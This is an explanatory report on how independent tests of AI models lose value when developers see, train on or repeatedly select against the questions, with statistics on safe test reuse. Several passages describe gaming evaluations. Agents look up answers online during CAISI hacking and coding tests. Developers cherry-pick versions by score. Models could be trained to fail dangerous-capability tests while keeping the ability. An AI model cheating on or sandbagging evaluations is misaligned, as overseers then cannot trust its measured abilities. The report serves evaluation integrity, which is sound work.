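# Independent testing of AI models when the first test uses up the evidence

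## What held-out tests are and how outsiders test AI models

A held-out test is a set of questions or tasks that an AI model's developer has neither seen nor used to build the model. Governments, nonprofits and university researchers use these tests to find out what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or talk a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The developer often runs the model on its own servers and doesn't give anyone else a copy. Outside testers then have to send their questions to the developer, and once the developer has seen them, they are no longer held out.

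Suppose an evaluator writes 1,200 such questions and sends them all to a closed model, which gets 720 right, or 60%. The developer may now have all 1,200 questions in its server logs. Three months later, a second evaluator checks the result by sending the same questions to the same address, and counts 960 right answers, or 80%. The first evaluator may have marked too harshly, or the developer may have put a better model behind the same name. The developer may also have trained a newer version on the logged questions, deliberately or accidentally, so that the model learned the answers. The evaluators could find a marking error by re-marking the old replies. But to tell whether the model is better or has learned the answers, they would need new questions of the same difficulty, which neither of them has.

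Some test-makers already plan for the risk that testing a model will expose their questions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that sets reasoning puzzles for AI systems, requires every company whose model it tests to agree to retain no data, under its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*. The foundation still concedes that puzzles sent to outside servers may leak over time, so it calls them its "Semi-Private" set. It keeps a separate private set for a competition and gives a few trusted parties access to it. In the ARC-AGI-2 version of the test, each set has 120 puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) give the risk of leaks as the reason OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the semi-private puzzles.

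### The model and what surrounds it

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. In today's chatbots and AI agents, that program is a neural network, and what it does with an input depends largely on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. During training, software runs examples through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called "open-weight" models. Developers of closed models guard the weights as their most valuable property.

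Developers keep training and updating their models, so one product name can cover several sets of weights over time. A snapshot is one fixed, identified version. The leak of the 1,200 questions would do no harm if the second evaluator could be certain of testing the same snapshot as the first, with the same software and instructions around it, because unchanged weights cannot have learned from the leaked questions. But an outside evaluator sees only a product name and the model's replies. Bucknall and his co-authors point out that a developer may gain from swapping versions between a test and a commercial release, because the version that does best in a safety test need not be the one that sells best. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, so that two evaluators could tell they had tested the same version without learning how the developer built it.

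The configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes a model's behaviour. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text), tools such as web search, filters that block harmful requests, the software that serves the replies, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, recommends that evaluators record all of this along with the model version. Two companies serving the same weights can deliver materially different capabilities, for example because one of them stores the weights at lower precision to save money (quantisation). Even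 at temperature zero, where chance should play no part, replies can differ from run to run because of how servers batch requests.

The second evaluator may test a different system from the first, even if everyone has acted honestly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that providers switch to weaker or quantised models without telling anyone when their servers are overloaded, and that updates during a test invalidate the results gathered so far.

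### Training, development and test data

Machine-learning developers keep three sets of data separate. They use training data to set the model's weights, development data to guide choices such as which version to keep, and test data only to measure the result. They separate the sets because when they choose a version by its score, that score tends to overstate how good the version is. If a team tries twenty versions and keeps the one that did best on a given set of questions, some of its lead will be luck on those particular questions.

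Before evaluators report a score, they try out prompts and settings to bring out what the model can do, which the field calls elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that elicitation can overstate a model's abilities if the evaluator tunes and tests on the same tasks, so its staff use separate tasks for each. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five items for a first look, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the reported result, with no item in more than one group. It treats the percentages as a starting point, because the number of items in each group matters more than the group's share of the total.

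That rule would leave 240 to 360 of the 1,200 questions for the final score, which would make the score less precise. At the usual 95% level, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points either way on 1,200 questions and about 5.5 on 300. The split also protects only against the evaluator's own tuning. The evaluator sends the tuning questions to the developer's servers too, so the developer may hold most of the collection before the final test begins.

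### Why unseen questions say more

A model can correctly answer a question from its training data through ability or memory, and the score does not show how much each contributed. It cannot have memorised a question it has never seen. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, describe a 2023 comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. The sample is small, but chance would almost never produce such a clean split, and memorisation is the most likely explanation. Bucknall and colleagues give a subtler example. GPT-4 could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code, which looked like a striking feat of general reasoning to anyone who did not know that many TikZ drawings of animals were already on the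 internet. Those similar examples could have helped the model even if it had never seen that exact task.

Users and regulators mostly want to know how a model will handle requests that nobody wrote down in advance. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* gives this as the purpose of the foundation's hidden puzzles, which should show whether a system can generalise beyond the examples it has learned. But a secret test can still be too easy or measure the wrong thing.

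Schools and universities have kept exam papers secret for much the same reason. Truong and colleagues use the SAT, the American college admission test, as their template, but they note that human candidates leave with only a hazy memory of some of the questions. A model running on a developer's servers must receive the full text of every question to answer it, so the developer can store and copy the questions perfectly.

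*LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues that closed tests delay overfitting but make it harder for outsiders to see why a score changed or what it means. Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions private but publishing the design, which covers what the test should measure and the evidence that it does. Outsiders could then criticise the method, but they could not rerun the test as they could a public one. The public would still have to rely on the few people who hold the questions, which makes a second evaluator among them more valuable.

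Researchers mostly use three terms for the ways test questions become unreliable. Contamination means that test items, or close variants of them, are in a model's training data. Leakage means that the items have reached someone who should not have them, whether or not anyone trains on them. Overfitting means that a model is so closely fitted to particular questions that its score on them overstates its ability. This report uses "used up" as a general term covering all three. A test item is used up when it no longer gives independent evidence for a stated claim about a stated model. The definition specifies the model because questions that leaked in June may be worthless for testing a model that finished training in September but still good for testing one whose developer published its weights in May.

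### Who does the testing

Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, places testers on a spectrum according to how closely they are tied to the developer. The "first party" is the developer's own staff, who know the model best and have the deepest access to it. "Second parties" are outsiders whom the developer has invited or hired. "Third parties" are independent and can be anyone, such as an academic, a journalist, or a doctor who notices that a chatbot gives bad advice about doses. Longpre regards the three as complements, since no company employs people who know every profession and speak every language in which its model is used. *FLARE-AI* (2026) adds that independent testers have no conflict of interest and can react quickly when a new problem appears.

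Sources use these labels differently. Longpre counts the UK AI Security Institute as a second party because it works by arrangement with the companies, while the institute calls itself a third-party evaluator. In this report, "third-party evaluator" means any person or body outside the developer that tests a model and reports on it. Where it matters whether evaluators work by arrangement with the developer, they are described as "invited" or "independent".

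Invited evaluators get more access than independent ones. They see models before release and may get versions with the safety filters removed, but they depend on the company's goodwill. Bucknall and colleagues note that such tests rest on voluntary agreements, so a developer who dislikes an evaluator's terms can walk away. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites a disclosure by METR, a prominent nonprofit evaluator, that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. An independent evaluator has no such relationship to protect, but usually gets only the access that any paying customer has.

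### How evaluators reach a model

Outside evaluators can test a model through its public application programming interface (API), the same access paying customers get. The evaluator's software sends prompts to the developer's servers and receives the replies. This needs no special permission and shows the model roughly as customers meet it, but the developer can in principle record every prompt. Some developers offer contracts under which they keep no data, though Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify compliance. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a test of privacy protection in AI agents that operate computer screens, still restricts its private tasks to services that can promise adequate limits on data retention and use.

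Early API access works the same way, except that the developer gives chosen evaluators access before the public release, so they can report a danger while there is still time to act on it. Evaluators often have very little time. NPR found that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. Charnock and Casper (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that limits on access, information and time can make such tests less rigorous. The prompts still go to the developer, so early access does not make the questions any more secret.

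Evaluators can also work inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would have employee-like access. Evaluators with such access may be able to read internal documents and watch how the company runs its own tests, which no API allows. But if they run secret test questions on the company's machines, the company could see those questions unless some further safeguard keeps them secret.

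An evaluator that has a model's weights can run the model on its own hardware, so the test questions never leave its machines. It can also keep the files and test the same snapshot again a year later. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, but developers of closed models have strong reasons to refuse to share the weights. A stolen copy would give a competitor the product of very expensive training and could give a dangerous tool to people who would misuse it. When the evaluator hosts the model itself, a wrong setting or a bug in the serving software can also make the model perform worse without anyone noticing. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a trial run on the exploratory questions to check whether the results roughly match scores published by the developer or others.

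In intermediate arrangements, the model answers the questions in an environment that neither side fully controls. The US standards agency NIST (2026) has started a programme that tests volunteered models on unseen data in its own sealed-off environment. Some researchers propose using secure enclaves, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory while a program works on it.

How a tester reaches a model is separate from how much of it the tester can see. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) distinguishes access to outputs alone, partial access to the calculations inside the network, and full access to weights and training procedures. An ordinary question-and-answer held-out test needs only the outputs, so outsiders can run one on almost any model, and most do so through the connection that exposes their questions.

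A second test can catch the first tester's mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that replication often reveals errors in the original procedure or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. A second test can also settle a dispute when a developer and an evaluator publish different scores, or show whether the developer has fixed a fault found in the first test. Old questions are least reliable for checking a fix, because the developer changed the model after having the chance to read them.

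## How a first test uses up evidence

### What "used up" means

A model cannot learn from leaked questions unless its weights change, so the first evaluator in the opening example could retest the same snapshot with the same 1,200 questions the next day. But the evaluator loses evidence about later versions, and about any model the developer has adjusted or chosen based on the first result.

Whether a question is used up also depends on the claim being tested. An answer supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures the strength of that support. Suppose the claim is that a model can solve a certain kind of problem. If models with this ability get 90% of such problems right and models without it get 10%, a correct answer to an unseen question is nine times as likely when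 the claim is true. But a model that has memorized the answer will reply correctly whether or not it has the ability, so the ratio falls to one and the question is used up for that claim about that model.

A first test can also weaken the evidence without using it up completely. If there is a one in ten chance that the model has learned the answer, the ratio drops from 9 to about 4.8. Asking more questions from the same batch doesn't remove the doubt, because a developer who trained on one logged question probably trained on all of them. A model without the ability would then get a near-perfect score at least one time in ten, so even 1,200 correct answers could not favour the claim by more than ten to one.

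A wrong answer to an old question is still as strong evidence against the ability as it was in the first test, because a model that had memorised the answer would have got it right. If the second evaluator in the opening example had found 60% again instead of 80%, the old questions would have been enough to show that the new version was probably no better. This assumes that nobody wants the model to score badly, which is not always true of tests for dangerous abilities.

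A reply that is useless as evidence for one claim can still support another. If a model has memorised the answer to a question about making a pathogen more infectious, a correct reply no longer shows that it can reason about such problems, but it still shows that the model will give that answer to anyone who asks.

### From the server log to the training data

A prompt that reaches the developer's servers compromises the test only if the servers store it, someone adds it to a training set, and the model retains what it learns from it. Developers often search their training data for well-known public tests and delete the matches. They can't do this for a secret test because they don't have a list of its questions.

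A logged prompt is also less useful for training a model than a published test. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes leaks of the question alone from leaks of the question with its answer. The server log holds the question and the model's reply, which may be wrong. A developer that trained on the raw log could teach the next version to repeat old mistakes. To raise the score, the developer would need correct answers from its staff or from a stronger model.

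In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much exposure to a test it takes to inflate a model's score. They trained dozens of small language models from scratch, each with 34 million to 344 million weights. The training text included between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about the same as models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum.

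The paper's figures imply that 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text. A few thousand stray prompts would be a far smaller share of a commercial model's data, so accidentally training on a server log once may have very little effect. But larger models gained more from any given number of copies, and commercial models are far larger than these. With even one copy, almost all the models predicted the test's text better than the researchers estimated they could after unlimited training on clean text. That estimate extrapolates a curve from five small model sizes, so it is weak evidence about frontier models. Further training on fresh text diluted the effect, more readily in the larger of the models compared. The study doesn't establish how many copies it would take to noticeably affect a frontier model.

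The same few thousand prompts would have more influence during fine-tuning, which follows the main training run and uses far fewer examples. When Xu and colleagues trained an existing model on 1,000 benchmark questions, fine-tuning on the solutions left clearer signs of memorisation than training on the full text did.

A developer can also raise a model's score by training it on questions that merely resemble those in the test. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. A developer that serves its own model to the site receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on mixtures with increasing shares of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of prompts of the same type. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to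 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, while its performance on other tasks improved little. The model had become better at pleasing Arena visitors, but anyone who took the higher score as a sign of general quality would have been misled, even if no ArenaHard question had leaked.

### Fixing the failures

Evaluators often share test questions with developers on purpose. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives dangerous medical advice on 40 of 200 prompts. Telling the developer which 40 lets the company fix those failures with further training or a filter. If the next version handles all 40 safely, that shows the fix works on those prompts, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will safely handle the thousands of similar prompts that patients will write.

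The closest experimental evidence comes from the MATH study, in which Schaeffer and colleagues made two new versions of the test, one with only the wording changed and one with only the numbers changed. Models that had memorised the original test did no better on either version than models that had never seen it. A fix that relied on memorising the old prompts would pass them again but fail when a user phrased the request differently.

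These models were too small to have much mathematical ability, and even the clean ones scored close to zero, so they had little to rely on except memory. A large model may learn a general lesson from 40 corrections, but retesting it on the same 40 prompts can't show whether it has, because a narrow fix and a general one would produce the same result. The evaluator needs fresh prompts of the same kind to tell them apart.

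### Choosing a version by its score

A test can lose value even if the developer never sees the questions or changes the model's weights. If the developer tests several versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score, that score partly reflects luck, as in the earlier example of the team with twenty versions.

Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test versions privately and publish only the results they liked. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Without access to the private scores, they could not calculate how much Meta gained.

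They ran their own experiment instead, submitting two identical copies of one model under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the gap. A developer free to publish only the higher score could therefore have gained four places by luck. When they submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

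The paper also simulates the gain from testing many versions, but its figures are inconsistent. It gives about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. The experiment with identical copies is better evidence that the effect exists. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the site, as the paper discloses.

A company that uses votes on Chatbot Arena to pick its highest-scoring model cannot use the same votes to show that the model deserves its score. New votes collected after the choice would give a fair estimate. Keeping the prompts secret would not have solved this problem, because visitors already write new ones every day.

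### Publishing the questions

Publishing a test gives every developer the questions at once, usually with the answers. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a paper on a language test with private questions, notes that researchers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but can't undo it.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a private counterpart to GSM8k, a public test of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI had released in 2021. They wanted to find out how much less useful the public test had become as evidence. The private test, GSM1k, had 1,205 new problems, which people wrote without help from any language model. If the two tests were equally hard, models that did worse on GSM1k had probably learned some of the GSM8k answers.

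To make the new test comparable to the old one, the researchers matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. When they showed people four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models whose training data predates GSM8k also did about equally well on both tests.

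Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. Models that were better at reproducing GSM8k's text also tended to have larger drops, which points to memorisation. But the strongest models of the time showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models could solve new problems of this difficulty even if the old ones had been in their training data. They point out that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

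This 2024 result is reassuring about easy tests. A model that can already solve about 95% of new problems can gain little from memorising old ones. On a test where the best models would score 30% without memorising any problems, memorisation could raise scores much more, and GSM1k can't show how much.

Xu and colleagues looked for signs that 31 models had been trained on public tests. They had ChatGPT paraphrase the questions, then compared how well each model predicted the original and the paraphrased text. A model that predicts the original much better was probably trained on it. About half of the models appeared to have been trained on the practice questions that come with the arithmetic and mathematics tests. Developers are allowed to use practice questions, but comparisons are unfair if only some developers do so and they don't disclose it.

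There was less evidence about the actual test questions. The small model Qwen-1.8B correctly continued every sampled passage in 25 questions from the MATH test set, compared with 223 of GSM8k's practice questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the models, which is true only if practice questions count as benchmark data.

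In a more recent test, accuracy was no higher on published questions than on unpublished ones. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) contains 142 questions about Australian medical rules, such as which vaccines the government pays for. Epstein published 30 of them and held out the other 112. Across 28 models, accuracy was 68.3% on the public questions and 72.0% on the held-out ones. Only 7 of the models did better on the public questions.

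Epstein warns that this is not a test of contamination, and the design supports his warning. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, he did not match the two groups for difficulty, so the public questions may have been harder, which would hide any benefit from memory. The first release also dates from July 2026 and the last models were run in October, so most of the models had probably finished their main training before they could have learned from it. He says a proper test would need either a marker string planted in the public files, which a contaminated model might reproduce, or a published digital fingerprint of the held-out set.

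Evaluators sometimes publish a test deliberately once it has served its purpose. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025 because they expected school arithmetic to be too easy by then, and the problems are now on the data-sharing site Hugging Face in Scale AI's *gsm1k*. Others reveal test content unintentionally when they publish transcripts of test runs, which contain the questions and often correct solutions. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of the tasks. Outsiders can then check how the evaluator ran the test, while the remaining tasks stay unseen.

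### Agents with access to the web

An AI agent that can use the internet during a test may disclose the test questions. If it types a question into a search engine, the search company receives the wording. CAISI has seen agents use FactorDB, a public database of factorised numbers, while solving code-breaking challenges, and looking up a number there means sending it to the site. CAISI counts this as a legitimate use of the internet, and one number reveals very little, but an agent that pasted the whole task into an outside service would disclose all of it.

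Agents also look up answers online during tests, and CAISI has measured how often. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. They searched CAISI's old test logs with an AI tool and checked the cases of successful cheating by hand. In Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, agents succeeded by finding the answer online in 0.3% of the logs. In SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faults in real software, they looked up the later, repaired code in 0.1%. Both figures are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed some cases.

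*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in agents that answer questions by searching the web. An agent finds a page with the test question and its answer, and can copy the answer instead of working it out. CAISI stresses that this differs from contamination of the training data because it can happen even if the test is newer than the model.

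A frozen snapshot is safe to test again only if its configuration doesn't give it access to published test material. Suppose one evaluator publishes a question in May and another gives it to the same snapshot in June. Publication doesn't help the model if it has no web access, but with access it may find the answer in seconds. The question is then used up for that configuration, even though the weights are identical. CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline, but in its cybersecurity tests it lets agents install software and visit a list of approved sites.

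### Hard cases

An evaluator who downloads an open-weight model and runs it offline uses up no evidence, because the developer never receives the questions. The developer may still learn from the published score which ability is weak and work on it. If the developer improves that ability in general, the old questions will measure the improvement correctly. The questions lose value if the evaluator releases them, or if the developer uses scores on them to choose between versions of its next model.

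Questions that a developer has logged but never trained on are as fresh as ever. The developer's staff could use them with confidence if they had complete records of the training data. An outsider who has seen only the replies must allow for some chance that the next model has learned the answers, and if that chance is one in ten, a correct answer loses almost half of its weight as evidence. So a question can be used up for the public while still giving the developer good evidence. In this report, "used up" refers to the evidence available to people outside the company, because they are the people an independent test is meant to inform.

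Suppose next that the developer never sees the questions and hears only whether the model passed. The developer learns almost nothing from a single verdict, but can keep submitting new versions until one passes. If each version was unsafe and had a 5% chance of passing by luck, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 27 versions would pass is about 75%. That pass would be almost no evidence that the model was safe, even though the questions were still secret. Repeated use weakens a test faster when the developer receives more results or more detailed ones.

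Some AI products save notes about earlier conversations and use them in later ones. If such a product saves a test question, and perhaps the evaluator's comments on its answer, the second test is no longer independent of the first, even though the weights have not changed, because the notes are part of the configuration. The evaluator can reuse the questions after erasing the notes or opening a new account that has none. If the evaluator can't be sure the notes are gone, they should treat the questions as used up for that product, though the questions remain good for testing the same weights without the notes.

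Developers want models to decline harmful requests, so after a refusal test leaks, the suspicious result is a refusal, whereas on a capability test it is success. If the company has trained the model to reject the exact prompts in the test, or has put them on a filter's block list, a refusal shows only that those prompts no longer work. If the model still complies with one of them, that is strong evidence of a fault, because the company had the chance to correct it.

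The same suspicion applies to tests for dangerous capabilities when a low score would let a company release its model sooner. Seeing the questions could help a developer train the model to fail them without removing the underlying ability. Wrong answers would then be less trustworthy than correct ones, and the rule that failures keep their value would no longer hold.

### Whether contracts already prevent the loss

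A developer can agree with evaluators not to keep the prompts or train on them, and if it keeps its word, no logged question reaches a later model. When Zhang and colleagues sent GSM1k to commercial models, they relied on something weaker, their belief that providers typically do not train on data received through an API. They held back a small number of finished problems in case they were wrong. Trask and colleagues argue for stronger protection, but they accept that contracts and no-logging systems have long kept prompts from outside tests confidential. Many of them work at Google or at OpenMined, whose software they propose to use instead, so they have some interest in finding contracts inadequate.

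By the arithmetic above, a trusted contract helps a lot. If it cuts the chance that the model has learned the answers from 10% to 1%, the likelihood ratio of a correct answer rises from about 4.8 to 8.3, close to the original 9. A perfect score can then favour the claim by up to a hundred to one, rather than ten to one, which is enough for many purposes.

But a promise about logs covers only one way a test loses value. It does not stop a company from releasing whichever version scored best, and it does not help with failures that the evaluator reports so the company can fix them, or with questions that an agent sends to someone else's website. An evaluator would need separate terms for these, such as a limit on the number of versions submitted or a requirement that the company publish every score.

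Even the promise about logs is hard for an outside evaluator to check. The evaluator sees a setting or a signed document and the model's replies, but not what the servers store or what goes into the next training run. Trask and colleagues worry about bad faith, and also that private prompts could enter later training by accident. In Epstein's test, his control over data collection depended on how he accessed the models. For those he tested in July and September, he used a service that let him refuse data collection by the companies running them. For three models in October, he used a subscription that offered no such control for individual requests. He asked the same questions both ways, including the 112 he was holding out.

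An outsider can later look for signs of a breach by testing whether a new model can continue the text of the secret questions, but this method can miss a breach. Xu and colleagues examined the model Aquila2-34B knowing that the entire GSM8k test set had accidentally reached its training data. Their check for word-for-word recall still did poorly, apparently because the model had learned the questions in a different format.

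## How often the same test set can be reused

A developer that never trains on the test questions can still use each reported score to decide which version to submit next. Researchers call this adaptive reuse. If the developer learns only the results, statisticians can put an upper limit on how misleading later scores on the same questions become.

### Models fixed before the test

Suppose a developer has fixed k models before anyone runs the test, and the evaluator has drawn n questions independently from the kind it cares about. A model's true accuracy is the share of all such questions that it would get right. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that one model's score misses its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k scores misses by that much is at most k times as large, which gives the limit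 that Blum and Hardt (2015) use in *The Ladder*, 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of error that the evaluator will accept, and solving for ε gives

ε = sqrt(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With 1,000 questions and a 5% risk, the error is at most about 4.3 percentage points for one model and 6.4 for a hundred. The usual margin of error for a single score would be about 3 points. Hoeffding's limit is wider because it holds exactly, for any score and any number of questions. The limit grows slowly with the number of models, k, because k is inside a logarithm. Even 10,000 models would raise it only to about 8 points.

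### Models that depend on earlier results

If the developer chooses each model after hearing whether the earlier ones passed, it may build one of two second models depending on the first verdict, then one of four third models, and so on. It submits only a hundred models, but the test questions helped determine which hundred, so a guaranteed limit has to cover every model it might have submitted. There are almost 2^100 of those. Replacing k with 2^k in the formula raises the limit for 100 submissions from 6.4 points to about 19. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove the general rule: if everything the evaluator has revealed fits into k bits, or yes-or-no answers, the chance of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most 2^k.

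The table gives the limits in percentage points for 1,000 questions and a 5% risk.

| Submissions | Models fixed in advance | Models that depend on earlier verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| 27 | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 19.1 |

The evaluator would need about 8,800 questions to bring the last figure back down to 6.4. Exact scores use up a test faster than verdicts. A score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, or about ten bits, so ten exact scores widen the limit about as much as a hundred verdicts.

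These worst-case limits hold for every developer, even one that deliberately uses the verdicts to find models that happen to suit these questions. They also add up the risk of a misleading result for each of the 2^100 models as if those risks never overlapped, although successive versions of a model mostly get the same questions right. And a developer often changes a model for reasons unrelated to the last verdict, which leaves far fewer models that could actually arise.

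Still, someone can deliberately inflate their score on a reused test. Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a test with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits sheets of random answers, keeps the ones that score at least half, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The surviving sheets are right slightly more often than wrong, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 100 random sheets and 1,000 questions, the combined sheet should score about 57%, even though the attacker knows nothing about the subject and would get 50% on new questions. The attacker only needs to learn whether each submitted sheet scored at least half.

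### Stretching a test by revealing less

Dwork and colleagues designed a "reusable holdout", which lets an analyst check many results against the same hidden data. Their main version, Thresholdout, needs an open practice set and a secret holdout set of the same kind. Applied to AI models, it would work like this:

1. The developer submits a model, and the evaluator scores it on both sets.
2. The evaluator checks whether the two scores differ by more than a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
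3. If they don't, the evaluator reports the practice score, which the developer can already work out for itself. The developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If they do, the evaluator reports the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain that it also prevents overfitting, because if no single item has much influence on the answers, the analyst can't learn enough about particular items to fit a model to them.

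Every reported score is guaranteed, with high probability, to be within a chosen tolerance of the true score until the budget runs out. The number of test questions needed grows with the budget, but only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. In principle, a test set can therefore score a number of submissions exponential in its size, as long as the practice score is rarely far from the true score.

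Because of the constants in its proof, the theorem requires about 1.4 million questions for 100 submissions, a tolerance of 10 points, a 5% risk and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the constants for direct use, and they chose looser settings for their own experiment. They generated 10,000 practice examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label set by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst then picked the 500 attributes that best matched the labels, using the holdout set to confirm each match. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set. When the analyst accessed the holdout set through Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy. In a second experiment with 20 informative attributes, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

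A developer that trains on the practice set would soon exhaust the budget, because its practice scores would keep being too high. But the proof works with any first estimate, so the developer could submit its own prediction of the holdout score instead of its practice score. The evaluator would reveal little by confirming accurate predictions, and would use the budget only to correct inaccurate ones.

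Plain verdicts also reveal less when nearly all are the same. Dwork and colleagues use this in a second method, SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no queries and stops after giving the rarer answer a fixed number of times. If an evaluator stops after the third pass, 100 submissions can lead to at most about 4 million different models, which lowers the 19-point limit to just under 10 points.

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for the public ranking in a machine-learning contest, is simpler and needs no practice set. The organiser picks a step size, such as one point, and keeps each contestant's best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than the step, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old score, and the contestant learns only that the submission did not beat it by more than the step.

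A score between 0 and 100 can rise by at least one point only about a hundred times, however many models the contestant submits, so the number of possible histories stays small. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the published best score will probably be within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true accuracy of the best model so far, up to a constant factor. No method can do better than about sqrt(log(k)/n). On a test of 1,000 questions with a 10-point step, their proof limits the error to about 33 points for 100 submissions and 38 for 10,000. These limits are again far too loose for a useful score, but a hundred times as many submissions adds only about 5 points.

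In practice, the Ladder performed much better than these limits suggest. Blum and Hardt tried a version that sets its own step by checking whether each improvement is larger than chance would easily produce. Under the random-answer attack on 4,000 labels, the ordinary ranking became badly inflated, while the Ladder's scores were only slightly too high. They also reran a photo-rating contest with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and the rankings hardly changed.

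A developer could get around the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also has a drawback that matters more in safety testing than in contests. If a new version is worse than the last, the organiser repeats the old best score, so users would never learn that the model had become less safe.

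### How much reuse has hurt in practice

Researchers have found much less overfitting in older machine-learning tests than the worst case allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues studied CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost a decade. They built a new test set for each, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet one.

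Recht and colleagues concluded that the scores dropped because the new photographs were slightly harder, rather than because of years of overfitting. If overfitting were the cause, later models' gains should have been smaller on the new photographs, since those models had more chances to adapt to the old ones. But each point of improvement on the old test came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the order of the models barely changed. When the researchers used only the easiest candidates for the new ImageNet test, the models scored almost exactly the same as on the original.

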